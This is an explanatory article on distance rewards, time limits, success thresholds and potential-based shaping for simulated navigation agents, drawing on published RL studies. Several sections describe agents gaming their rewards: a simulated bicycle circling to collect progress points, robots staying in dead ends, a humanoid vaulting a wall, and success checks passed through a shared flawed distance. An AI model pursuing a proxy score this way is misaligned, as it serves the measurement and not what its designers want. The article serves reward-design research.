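# Distance rewards and success thresholds for simulated navigation agents

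## Reaching a goal, in rewards and in scores

Engineers often use reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot, vehicle or game character to travel to a given point. The program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. For navigation, an obvious reward is minus the distance to the goal, since this number rises as the agent gets closer. Engineers usually grade the trained agent by running it many times and counting the runs in which it comes within a fixed distance of the goal, such as half a metre.

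The distance reward and the success count are both proxies for what the designer wants, which is for the agent to reach the goal in an acceptable way. An agent can do well on either without doing that. The proxies often work well, but whether they do depends on details that can look minor, such as what ends a run and how distance is measured when there is a wall in the way.

### Episodes, returns and time limits

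An agent acts in steps. At each step it observes its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a reward along with a new situation, or state. The rule by which it picks is its policy. One run from start to end, such as a single trip through a maze, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step before the reward arrives. Murphy calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The agent therefore gains slightly by reaching the goal sooner. If γ is too small, the agent becomes short-sighted, and at γ = 0 only the next reward matters.

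Without discounting, a reward for reaching the goal may give an agent no reason to hurry. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, describes a robot that earns 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discount. The robot doesn't improve, and the student has to explain why. The likely answer is that every escape earns 1, however long it takes. A common choice for mazes is therefore a reward of −1 for each step before the escape.

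An agent that has learned nothing yet may wander in circles for ever, so most simulated tasks have a time limit. This gives an episode two ways to stop. It terminates when something happens that belongs to the task: the agent reaches the goal, or falls over. It is truncated when the clock runs out. The difference looks like bookkeeping, but most learning algorithms depend on it. They keep an estimate of each state's value, meaning the return the agent can expect from there onwards, and they update it with a target of this form:

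target = reward just received + γ × estimated value of the next state

The second term, which estimates future reward, is zero after a termination but must be kept after a truncation, because the agent could have continued. If the reward is minus the distance to the goal, zero is the highest possible value. A program that treats a time limit as a termination will therefore assign that value to a robot stopped five metres from its goal, recording a poor position as an excellent one. If the reward is given only on arrival, the same mistake makes a promising position look worthless.

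The mistake used to be common. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a note from the maintainers of a widely used library of simulated tasks, found that only one of the top four search results for tutorials on a popular algorithm in July 2022 handled the two endings correctly. The library now reports them separately. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes treating them differently as standard practice.

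Sometimes, though, the time limit is part of the task. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the agent must then be able to observe how much time remains. In their small example, an agent can wait in one place for no reward, or jump to another place for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment. An agent that can't observe the remaining time can't learn this, and if the episode lasts more than one step, the best it can do is never jump.

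### Why a point needs a radius

A simulated robot's position is usually a pair or triple of real numbers, and the chance of landing on one exact value is zero. Salt and Gallagher (2025), in *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason for an error margin, or tolerance, ε. The agent counts as having reached the goal when it is less than ε away.

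The mathematics does not determine how large the tolerance should be. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) suggests twice the width of the agent's body, which is 0.4 metres for a simulated robot 0.2 metres wide. The default in Stanford BEHAVIOR's *point navigation task* is 0.5. A task may also require the agent to stay within the tolerance for a set time. Salt and Gallagher require a simulated motor to stay within 0.001 of its target speed for ten steps, while their maze agent only has to get within 0.45 of its goal once.

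The goal also normally specifies only part of the agent's state. If it is given as a position, speed and heading are left open, so a car parked on the spot and a car crossing it at full speed have both reached the goal. *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration* (2022) points out that an agent with a second goal to reach may be unable to get there from some of the states that counted as success for the first.

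### Three rewards and two distances

Write d for the distance to the goal before a step and d′ for the distance after it. The three usual rewards are then:

- Sparse reward: r = 1 if d′ ≤ ε, otherwise 0
- Negative distance reward: r = −d′
- Progress reward: r = d − d′

A sparse reward is given only when the agent meets the success condition. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) still uses this form for robot learning. An agent that never happens to come within the tolerance receives only zeros, so a near miss earns the same reward as a hopeless attempt. Distance rewards are used mainly to avoid this problem.

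Different versions of the sparse reward can give the agent different incentives. *Imagine Beyond!* (2025) gives the reward only once per run, whereas other tasks give it at every step spent inside the tolerance, which gives the agent a reason to stay. *Density-based Curriculum for Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2021) uses 0 inside and −1 outside. Compared with a reward of 1 inside and 0 outside, this only subtracts a constant from every return when episodes have a fixed length, but it penalizes delay if the episode ends on arrival.

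The negative distance reward gives the agent information at every step. In the Farama Foundation's *Reacher*, a standard task with a two-jointed arm, the reward is minus the distance from fingertip to target, less a small penalty for large motor forces. The task has no termination condition, and each episode stops at a limit of 50 steps. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) use a hybrid reward in *Keeping Your Distance*. It depends on the state in which the episode ends, and is 1 if that state is within the tolerance and minus the distance otherwise.

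Without discounting, the progress rewards in an episode add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, because the intermediate distances cancel. A fast route and a slow one therefore receive the same total reward. *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) also subtracts 0.01 at each step, which gives the agent some incentive to take fewer steps. The progress reward is closely related to potential-based shaping, a type of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged under certain conditions.

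A small change in a reward formula can reverse an agent's incentive. The documentation of the Farama Foundation's *Point Maze*, in which a ball must roll to a target, defines its "dense" reward as the exponential of minus the distance, a number between 0 and 1. The description of the Farama Foundation's *Open-Dense*, a dataset from the same family of mazes, defines it as minus the distance. Both rewards rise as the ball approaches the target, but they create opposite incentives if the episode ends once the ball is within 0.5 metres. Under the exponential, a ball that stays at 0.51 metres collects about 0.60 per step until time runs out, while a ball that moves within 0.5 metres collects about 0.61 once and then nothing. Under minus the distance, a ball that stays at 0.51 metres loses 0.51 per step, and moving closer ends the episode and stops the loss.

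These formulas do not specify how to measure distance. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance ignores obstacles, while geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path the agent could travel. Suppose a robot is 0.2 metres from the midpoint of a thin wall six metres long, and the goal is directly opposite, 0.2 metres from the other side. The straight-line distance is 0.4 metres and the geodesic distance is about 6. With a tolerance of 0.5 metres, the robot has already arrived by straight-line distance, though it still has about 6 metres to travel. As it correctly heads for the end of the wall, its straight-line distance grows from 0.4 to 3 metres while its geodesic distance shrinks from about 6 to 3. It therefore loses reward for this move if the reward uses straight-line distance, but gains reward if it uses geodesic distance. For this reason, Anderson and colleagues recommend geodesic distance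 for judging whether an agent is near its goal. Computing the shortest paths requires a map of the environment, which a simulator can supply.

### One trajectory, four results

One example is an empty corridor, where the two distances agree. The goal is 3 metres from the start, the tolerance is 0.5 metres, the robot can move at most 1 metre per step, and the episode always lasts six steps. The robot sets off at full speed, brakes too late and stops 1 metre past the goal.

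| Step | Distance after the step (m) | Sparse | Negative distance | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1 | −5.8 | +2.0 |

This run gets a perfect score under the sparse reward if that reward is given only once per run. Under the progress reward, it gets 2 out of a possible 3. Under negative distance, the best possible total is −3.0 (two steps of approach, then standing on the goal), so the robot's total penalty is nearly twice the minimum. The run is a failure if success depends on the robot's final position.

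The sums are easier to interpret when compared with those of other robots. A second robot drives up quickly and stops 0.6 metres from the goal, just outside the tolerance. A third approaches slowly, at distances of 2.6, 2.2, 1.8, 1.4, 0.9 and finally 0.4 metres.

| Robot | Sparse | Negative distance | Progress | Within tolerance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoots | 1 | −5.8 | +2.0 | No |
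| Stops short | 0 | −5.4 | +2.4 | No |
| Creeps | 1 | −9.3 | +2.6 | Yes |

The only robot that passes the test has by far the worst sum under negative distance, and the robot that never reaches the goal has the best. This is partly because of the time limit. If all three stayed where they were for another 20 steps, the creeping robot would have the best sum, because it loses only 0.4 per step. The ranking also depends on the discount factor. With no time limit and γ = 0.99, the creeping robot beats the one that stops short, at −46.8 against −61.8. With γ = 0.9, it never catches up, at −10.0 against −7.8.

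Negative distance can still work as a reward for an empty corridor. A robot that drives straight to the goal and stays there ranks first in every column, so perfect training would produce the right behaviour under any of them. The columns differ only in how they rank imperfect behaviour. But a learning agent behaves imperfectly for most of its training, and sometimes at the end of it, so how a reward ranks flawed attempts has a large effect on the agent's final behaviour.

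### What is wanted, what is trained, what is counted

The true objective, the proxy reward and the success condition are separate things. The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the formula that training optimises. The evaluator sets the success condition, and the success rate is the share of test episodes that meet it.

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, keep the goal, the reward and the score unusually distinct. They want a simulated arm to reach a target quickly and stay there. They use three alternative rewards for this goal: minus the distance to the target, with a bonus of 1 inside it; 1 inside the target and 0 outside; and −1 per step until the fingertip arrives with almost no speed. They then judge the trained arms by two measures that none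 of the rewards use, the number of steps taken to reach the target and the number of steps spent on it.

Sutton and Barto advise that a reward should convey what the designer wants done, not how to do it. By that standard the sparse reward is the proper one, since both distance rewards also pay the agent for moving closer to the goal, which is advice about how to get there. That advice is sound in open space. Where it is not sound, the agent may earn a high proxy reward through behaviour that serves the true objective badly, which researchers call reward hacking. More generally, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) concludes that a sum of rewards can express a goal only if the goal meets certain conditions. In navigation, the more usual problem is that requirements such as not scraping the furniture were never included in any formula.

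The success condition is also a stand-in for what the designer wants. In the corridor, a designer who wanted a parcel delivered would fail the robot that overshoots, but one who wanted a photograph taken in passing might accept it. That robot passes if the test accepts the first moment inside the tolerance, but fails if the test checks its final position. Anderson and colleagues argue against the first-moment rule because it gives credit to an agent that reaches the goal by chance. They recommend having the agent signal that it has finished, and judging its position then. They also recommend a score called SPL, which gives successful runs less credit for taking a long route.

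The success rate is sometimes an independent check on the reward, but the two often share parts. Trott and colleagues reuse the distance function that defines success as the training reward, and they note that this needs no further knowledge of the task. However, a fault in the distance function then affects both the reward and the success rate. If the robot stays beside its wall, 0.4 metres from the goal in a straight line, and both the reward and the success test use straight-line distance, it loses only 0.4 per step and passes the test every time with a tolerance of 0.5 metres.

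## Mazes in which the way to the goal first leads away from it

A robot on the wrong side of a wall has to increase its straight-line distance to the goal before it can reach it. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for a person travelling from New York to Paris who tries to minimize the distance to Paris. This traveller may get stuck in the easternmost corner of a room, since a sensible trip, such as one that starts with the subway to the airport, will probably increase that distance many times.

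The corner is a local optimum because no small change in behaviour improves the score, though a very different behaviour would. Researchers call a task deceptive if following the score tends to lead to such places. They often study deception in mazes, where they can put a dead end as close to the goal as they like.

### Lehman and Stanley's hard maze

The best-known deceptive maze comes from work on evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of candidate controllers and create new ones by randomly changing the high scorers. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) describes an experiment that evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that indicate roughly where the goal lies. After 400 time steps, its score,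 or fitness, is 300 minus its straight-line distance from the goal. It succeeds if it finishes within 5 units of the goal.

Lehman and Stanley used two maps. The medium map has dead ends that run close to the goal. On the hard map, the search also has to pass through behaviours that score much worse before it can find one that scores better. They ran the same algorithm 40 times on each map, testing up to 250,000 robots per run, and compared fitness, chance and novelty as ways of choosing which networks to breed from. Novelty is the average distance between the point where a robot finished and the 15 nearest points where others had finished. The goal does not affect this score, though the program still checks whether each robot has reached it.

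| Networks chosen by | Medium map, runs solved | Hard map, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

On the hard map, the fitness-based search, which selected agents by their distance to the goal, did no better than random selection. Even on the medium map, it needed about three times as many tests as the novelty search.

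Novelty search works here because an enclosed maze has a limited number of places where a robot can finish. Once many robots have stopped in a dead end, stopping there again scores badly, and a search that keeps finding new places eventually finds the goal. A longer paper, *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), tested this by removing two of the outer walls. Robots could then be novel just by wandering into empty space, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for fitness-based search.

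In the same paper, Lehman and Stanley also tried rewarding robots for finishing at an unusual distance from the goal, whether large or small. This variant uses the same measurement as fitness but doesn't prefer small values, and it solved the hard maze in 11 runs out of 40. Fitness solved it in only 3, so the preference for small distances caused some of its failures. The variant's 11 is still far below 39, probably because a single distance can't distinguish between places on opposite sides of the goal.

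Lehman and Stanley concluded that a search sometimes does better if it ignores the objective. Boldi, Ding and Spector dispute this in *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023), where they solved a version of the maze while rewarding only progress towards the goal. They divided the maze into 4, 16 or 64 blocks, added up each robot's progress separately in each block, and treated the sums as separate objectives. To choose a parent, their algorithm shuffles the objectives, keeps the robots that do best on the first, then keeps the best of those on the second, and so on. A robot that moves away from the goal in one block and towards it in another can therefore become a parent even if its total progress is poor. Every version with several objectives found a way to the goal, but the version that used only the total did not.

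It seems that the distance measurements were useful and that adding them into one number was the mistake. But this approach differs less from novelty search than the paper's title suggests. Boldi and colleagues attribute their success to the variety that the method preserves in the population, and novelty search preserves variety too. Deceptive mazes remain a standard test for such methods. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) uses them, and counts a run as successful if it ends at a straight-line distance of less than 0.1 from the target.

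### Paired runs and anti-goals

Reinforcement learning agents fall into the same traps. Trott and colleagues studied these traps with their hybrid reward, which depends only on where the agent ends up. In their simplest example, the agent takes five steps along a warped circular track. The reward leads it from its starting position to a spot where the track comes near the goal before bending away again, and the agent learns to stop there.

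Their point maze covers a 10-by-10 area in which exactly one path connects any two squares. The agent knows its own coordinates and those of the goal but can't see the walls, and it has 50 steps to get within 0.15 of the goal. In their ant maze, a simulated four-legged robot has 500 steps to get within 1 unit of a goal at the other end of a U-shaped corridor, though other versions of this task define success differently. They trained agents on both mazes with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that changes the policy a little at a time. With the distance reward, the agents did not reach the goal in any of five runs on either maze. In the point maze, they consistently went to a corridor at the top and stayed there.

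The remedy is a method called Sibling Rivalry. It rests on the observation that if an agent is stuck, its better attempts show where. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Run the current policy twice, from the same start and towards the same goal.
2. Give each run an "anti-goal", which is the point where the other run ended.
3. Give a run a reward of 1 if it ended within the tolerance. Otherwise give it min(0, a − d), where d is the distance from its end point to the goal and a is the distance from its end point to the anti-goal.
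4. Update the policy using the run that ended farther from the goal. Use the closer run as well only if it reached the goal, or if the two runs ended within a set distance of each other.

Suppose there is a dead end 2 metres from the goal. If both runs stop there, then a = 0 and each gets −2. If one instead stops 6 metres from the goal and 5 metres from its sibling, it gets −1, which is better than the −2 for staying. The plain distance reward would have given it −6. But the run that stayed in the dead end gets min(0, 5 − 2) = 0, the best score possible without reaching the goal. Learning from that run would pull the policy back into the dead end, so step 4 leaves that run out.

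The correction also fades when one run reaches the goal. That run ends almost at the goal, so a and d are almost equal for its sibling. The sibling then gets about 0 if it fails and 1 if it succeeds, which is the sparse reward.

Trott and colleagues compared this with two ways of learning from the sparse reward. Curiosity adds a bonus for situations that the agent's model fails to predict. Relabelling treats the place a failed run reached as if it had been the goal.

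| Method | Point maze, runs that found the goal | Ant maze, runs that found the goal |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with distance reward | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| PPO with Sibling Rivalry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| PPO with curiosity | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Relabelling | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The three relabelling runs that found the goal in the ant maze never reached it reliably. What an agent learns about places near the start evidently doesn't carry over well to a goal at the far end.

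Five runs is a small number, but 5 against 0 on two different mazes is unlikely to be luck. The comparison with curiosity and relabelling is harder to interpret, because those methods had only the sparse reward while Sibling Rivalry also used the distance. Another baseline gave the agent a bonus for each region of the maze it visited during a run. It found the goal slightly sooner than Sibling Rivalry but solved the mazes less consistently, since an agent can visit many regions without reaching the goal.

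A weakness of Sibling Rivalry is that someone has to choose the set distance in step 4. In the point maze, the agent explored too much and progressed slowly when the value was too small, and it returned to the top corridor when the value was too large. In a U-shaped maze with very long sides, nearly every point is farther from the goal than the dead end is, and only a narrow range of values worked. Trott and colleagues deliberately made the ant maze hard by placing all the goals at the far end. They note that the task becomes considerably easier if goals are spread over the whole maze, because the agent can then learn from the near ones first.

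A distance reward can trap an agent even where it never has to move away from the goal. In another of their tasks, the agent moves around a 13-by-13 grid and switches pixels on or off to copy a picture, and the distance is the number of wrong pixels. The agent could reach the goal with switches that each reduce the distance. But an untrained agent switches pixels more or less at random, which usually makes the picture worse, so PPO quickly learns not to switch any.

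### Learning traps and wrong optima

In all of these experiments, reaching the goal was still the best possible outcome. Lehman and Stanley scored only the robot's final position, as did Trott and colleagues in their mazes, so a robot at the goal would have outscored every robot in a dead end. The failure was a learning trap, because training didn't find the behavior that would have scored highest.

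A distance reward given at every step can cause a different problem, a wrong optimum. In that case the agent earns more by staying in the dead end than by going to the goal, so a perfect learner would stay.

For example, suppose a robot is behind a wall, 4 metres from its goal, and loses 4 points of reward for each step it waits there. The way round takes 20 steps, at an average distance of 8 metres from the goal. For simplicity, assume the robot loses exactly 8 points at each of these steps and none after it arrives. Without discounting, it loses 160 points by taking the detour, or 4 points times the number of steps in the episode by waiting. The detour is therefore better only if the episode lasts more than 40 steps. In a 30-step episode, the robot has plenty of time to reach the goal, but it would lose 160 points by going and only 120 by staying.

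Discounting has a similar effect, because the cost of the detour comes early and the benefit comes late. With no time limit, the discounted costs are:

waiting = 4 + 4γ + 4γ² + … = 4 / (1 − γ)

detour = 8 + 8γ + … + 8γ¹⁹ = 8(1 − γ²⁰) / (1 − γ)

The detour is cheaper if 8(1 − γ²⁰) < 4, which means γ²⁰ > ½, or γ greater than about 0.966.

| γ | Cost of waiting for ever | Cost of the detour | Shortest episode in which the detour wins |
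|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40 | 70 | none |
| 0.95 | 80 | 103 | none |
| 0.98 | 200 | 133 | 55 steps |
| 0.99 | 400 | 146 | 46 steps |
| 1 | unlimited | 160 | 41 steps |

The last column assumes that the episode terminates when time runs out. If the learning algorithm treats the time limit as a truncation instead, it also includes the estimated penalty for waiting after the limit, so the result depends on γ rather than on the length of the episode.

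Values of γ below 0.966 occur in practice. *The Courage to Stop* (2025) uses 0.95 in a point maze with dead ends, 50-step episodes and a reward based on straight-line distance. At that value, a detour that doubles the robot's distance from the goal is worth taking only if it lasts 13 steps or fewer. A modified training method got agents past the dead ends in that maze, which suggests that the detours were mild enough that reaching the goal was still the better choice.

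The two problems need different remedies. Better exploration can free an agent from a learning trap, but it won't help with a wrong optimum, because an agent that tries the detour and estimates its return correctly will go back to waiting. In that case the designer has to change the reward, the discount factor or the time limit. To find out which problem an agent has, the designer can steer it to the goal with a script and compare the return with that of staying put.

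Without that check, a failure can be hard to diagnose. Jiang and Qin (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Distance Gradient*, built a map with a dead end near the goal. The dead end is at most 10 steps from the start, while the goal is more than 80 steps away. An agent trained with minus the distance as its reward went into the dead end and never left. This could be a learning trap, since the map is certainly hard to explore and an agent with a sparse reward failed there too. It could also be a wrong optimum. With γ = 0.99, an 80-step detour gives a higher return than waiting in the dead end only if the agent's distance from the goal while it waits is more than about 0.55 times its typical distance on the detour, and the dead end was deliberately placed close to the goal.

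### Measuring distance along the route

Using geodesic distance instead of straight-line distance removes both problems, at least for an agent that can move at full speed in any direction. Suppose the shortest route is 20 metres long and the agent covers 1 metre per step. If it follows the route, its geodesic distance after t steps is 20 − t, and no other sequence of moves could make that distance smaller. Following the route is therefore the best choice at every step, for any discount factor and episode length. The dead end is also no longer a local optimum, because the first step back towards the opening already earns a better reward.

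*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward of this kind for grid mazes. A program finds the distance by counting cells outwards from the goal, around walls. Half of the reward depends on how much of the shortest route remains at the end of the run, and the other half on reaching the goal by a short path. If the shortest route is 20 cells, an agent that stops 5 cells from the goal gets 0.375, and one that arrives after 25 moves gets 0.9. An agent that stops in a dead end beside the goal, but 20 or more cells away by the route, gets nothing.

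Computing the route distance requires a map, which a robot in an unfamiliar building does not have. Several researchers have therefore tried to learn an approximate route distance from the agent's own movements. *The Laplacian in RL* (2018) has an agent wander at random, then assigns coordinates to each place so that places the agent can easily move between are close together. Half of the reward is minus the distance to the goal in these coordinates, and the other half is the sparse reward. In a single open room, this did about as well as straight-line distance, and both beat the sparse reward alone. In a two-room map and a harder maze, the learned distance was clearly better than the alternatives.

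These coordinates don't reproduce route distances exactly. *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adjusts them to better reflect how hard it is to get from one place to another, and its agents reached the same performance in less than half as many steps.

Jiang and Qin instead learn the number of steps to the goal directly. Their estimate for each state is one more than the estimate for the next state, and zero at the goal. On the map with the dead end, their agent got trapped early in training, like the others, but later got out and found the goal. On a larger map resembling city streets, it succeeded about half the time, compared with about 20 per cent for two standard methods. Adding waypoints raised its success rate to about 80 per cent.

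A learned distance does not fully replace a map, because it depends on what the agent has already explored. Random wandering covers a small grid much better than a long corridor, and an agent that has never got past the dead end has no data for learning how long the way round is.

### Straight lines without a distance reward

Agents can still prefer straight lines when they are trained without a distance reward. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained agents with no such reward. Their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, maps states and goals to points in an abstract space, so that each state lies close to the states the agent later reached from it. The agent then chooses actions that bring it closer to the goal in that space.

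One test used a U-shaped maze in which a simulated ant must start by walking away from the goal. A network with 4 layers gave high values to positions near the start, on the wrong side of the wall, apparently because they were close to the goal in a straight line. With 64 layers, the values followed the corridor. The shallow network's values acted much like a straight-line distance reward, presumably because straight-line distance is easy to represent and is accurate over short stretches.

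Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL*, measured this bias in a longer maze. They chose positions that were close to the goal in a straight line but far from it by route, and calculated the direction in which the network's values rose fastest. With the usual flat geometry, that direction tended to point at the wall. When they switched the abstract space to hyperbolic geometry, the bias disappeared. In hyperbolic geometry, the amount of room grows very quickly with distance, much as the number of branches grows in a tree. A maze has a similar structure because its routes share corridors and then split.

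In a U-shaped maze for a simulated humanoid, a 64-layer hyperbolic network kept the agent at the goal for about 240 steps, compared with about 100 for a flat network of 1,024 layers. In an open arena, where the agent can go straight to the goal, the hyperbolic network did worse at the same setting. This supports the explanation that the hyperbolic network's gains are due to the walls.

In the humanoid mazes, Wang and colleagues found that their 256-layer agent learned to throw itself over the wall, which they present as a new capability. Klein and colleagues saw a 16-layer flat agent do the same, but it fell over in the goal area, which ended the episode. They consider the vault undesirable because the agent reaches the goal without learning to walk or to stay there. A success rate based on first arrival would count the vault as a full success, but both papers count the time steps the agent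 spends near the goal, so a humanoid that falls on landing scores very little.

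## The bicycle that circled: paying for progress

A progress reward gives the agent points for each metre it moves closer to the goal and deducts points for each metre it moves away. If the designer leaves out the deduction, the agent can keep collecting points by going round in circles.

The best-known case is the simulated bicycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). The rider had to learn to stay upright and reach a target 1,000 metres away. In the first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the rider for riding towards the target but did not punish it for riding away. The rider circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

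To see why circling was rewarded, suppose that each metre of progress toward the target earns 1 point and moving away loses none. On each lap of a circle with a radius of 50 metres, the rider's distance to the target falls from about 1,050 metres to 950, which earns 100 points, and then rises again. After ten laps the rider has earned 1,000 points, as many as for the whole trip to the target, and it can keep circling to earn more.

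Circling is not always the best plan under this reward. A straight ride earns 1 point per metre ridden, while a circle earns about 0.32, because the rider covers π metres for every metre of rewarded progress. Circling can earn more in total only by continuing after the straight ride would have ended. Without discounting, it overtakes the straight ride after about 3,100 metres. With discounting, and one metre per step, it earns more only if γ is above about 0.9996. Below that, riding straight earns more, so an agent that circles has got stuck on a worse plan while learning.

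Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, rebuilt the problem on a 20-by-20 grid, where the rewards probably do favour looping over reaching the goal. The agent starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and every move right or down earns an extra point. Discounted at γ = 0.99, the extra points total about 32 on the shortest route and about 50 if the agent alternates right and left forever. Looping is therefore better unless the goal is worth more than about 27 points. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes, the agent got worse at reaching the goal as training went on.

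Randløv and Alstrøm did get their rider to the target. They kept the extra reward separate from the basic task, and used one neural network to balance and another to steer. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024) reports that, some twenty years later, better algorithms learned both skills with a single agent and no extra reward. The simplest fix to the reward itself is to penalize the rider for moving away as much as it is rewarded for moving closer, so that the rewards and penalties over each lap add up to zero.

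### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds an extra reward to each step from s to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential works like height on a hillside. Without discounting, the agent gains as much reward for climbing a given height as it loses for descending it, so a walk that ends where it began adds no net reward. By the theorem, a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

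The proof takes a few lines. Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. The sum is therefore

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, γ is less than 1, and the potentials are bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The extra reward therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen points out that this preserves nearly optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

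His slides also give a small example in which each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it steps forward and back. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, stepping forward and back loses 2 points in total, the same as under the original rewards.

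The theorem also has a converse. Ng and colleagues show that any other kind of added reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer knows more about the task. Every such reward leads to suboptimal policies in some task, but not necessarily in the task at hand. The bicycle's one-sided reward would do no harm on a track where the rider could not turn round. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that a similar reward did much less damage when the task was to balance a pole on a cart, because an agent that loops there still keeps the pole up. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward that leave the optimal policies of a given task unchanged.

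### Earning points by standing still

For navigation, the obvious potential is minus the distance to the goal, Φ = −d. This produces an odd result. If γ = 0.99 and the agent stands still 10 metres from the goal, it earns

0.99 × (−10) − (−10) = +0.1

at every step. It seems that the designer has paid the agent to do nothing. But every other behaviour earns the same total in the end:

| Behaviour, starting 10 metres away | First step | Later steps | Discounted total |
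|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still for ever | +0.10 | +0.10 each | 10 |
| Walks to the goal at 1 metre per step and stays | +1.09 | +1.08, falling to +1.00, then 0 | 10 |
| Steps back 1 metre and stays there | −0.89 | +0.11 each | 10 |

The agent that walks to the goal collects 10 points in ten steps, and the idle agent collects the same total over several hundred. Which behaviour is best therefore depends on the task's own reward, and a single shaping reward is a very poor guide to whether a step was good. At the bicycle's starting distance of 1,000 metres, standing still would earn 10 points per step, and moving a metre in the wrong direction would earn 9.

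The ordinary progress reward, d − d′, leaves out the γ. If later rewards are still discounted, the totals are no longer equal. With no time limit, the discounted progress rewards add up to

d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

where d₀ is the starting distance and d₁, d₂ and so on are the distances after each step. The second bracket is the total penalty under the negative distance reward. Used alone, then, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a progress reward based on straight-line distance can also make waiting behind a wall better than taking the detour. The effect is much weaker when progress is only an addition to a large reward for arriving, because the factor 1 − γ is only 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

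### When the episode ends

The proof holds only if the term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes, which it may not do in an episode that stops after T steps. If the agent in the table has 50 steps and the program treats the time limit as a termination, the idle agent gets only 3.95 points, while the one that reaches the goal still gets 10. In effect, the program has added a penalty for the final distance, the kind of reward that trapped Trott and colleagues' agents in their mazes. Treating the limit as a truncation makes the two totals equal again, because the agent's estimate of future reward then includes the shaping rewards still to come.

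A real termination, such as a crash, needs a different remedy. Suppose the designer prefers positive numbers and uses Φ = 100 − d. A robot 10 metres from the goal has a potential of 90, and if it stands still it loses 0.9 points per step, or 90 in total. If it crashes on the spot and the program uses the potential of the crash site, it loses 0.9 points once and nothing after that. The shaping reward therefore makes crashing 89.1 points better than waiting.

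Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero solves this. An agent that crashes then loses 90 points at once, the same total as for any other behaviour. Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state.

### A starting guess, and how large to make it

Potential-based shaping cannot change which policy is optimal, so its only use is to speed up learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed that it has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values in an algorithm that keeps a table of them. A Q-value is the estimated return from taking a given action in a given state.

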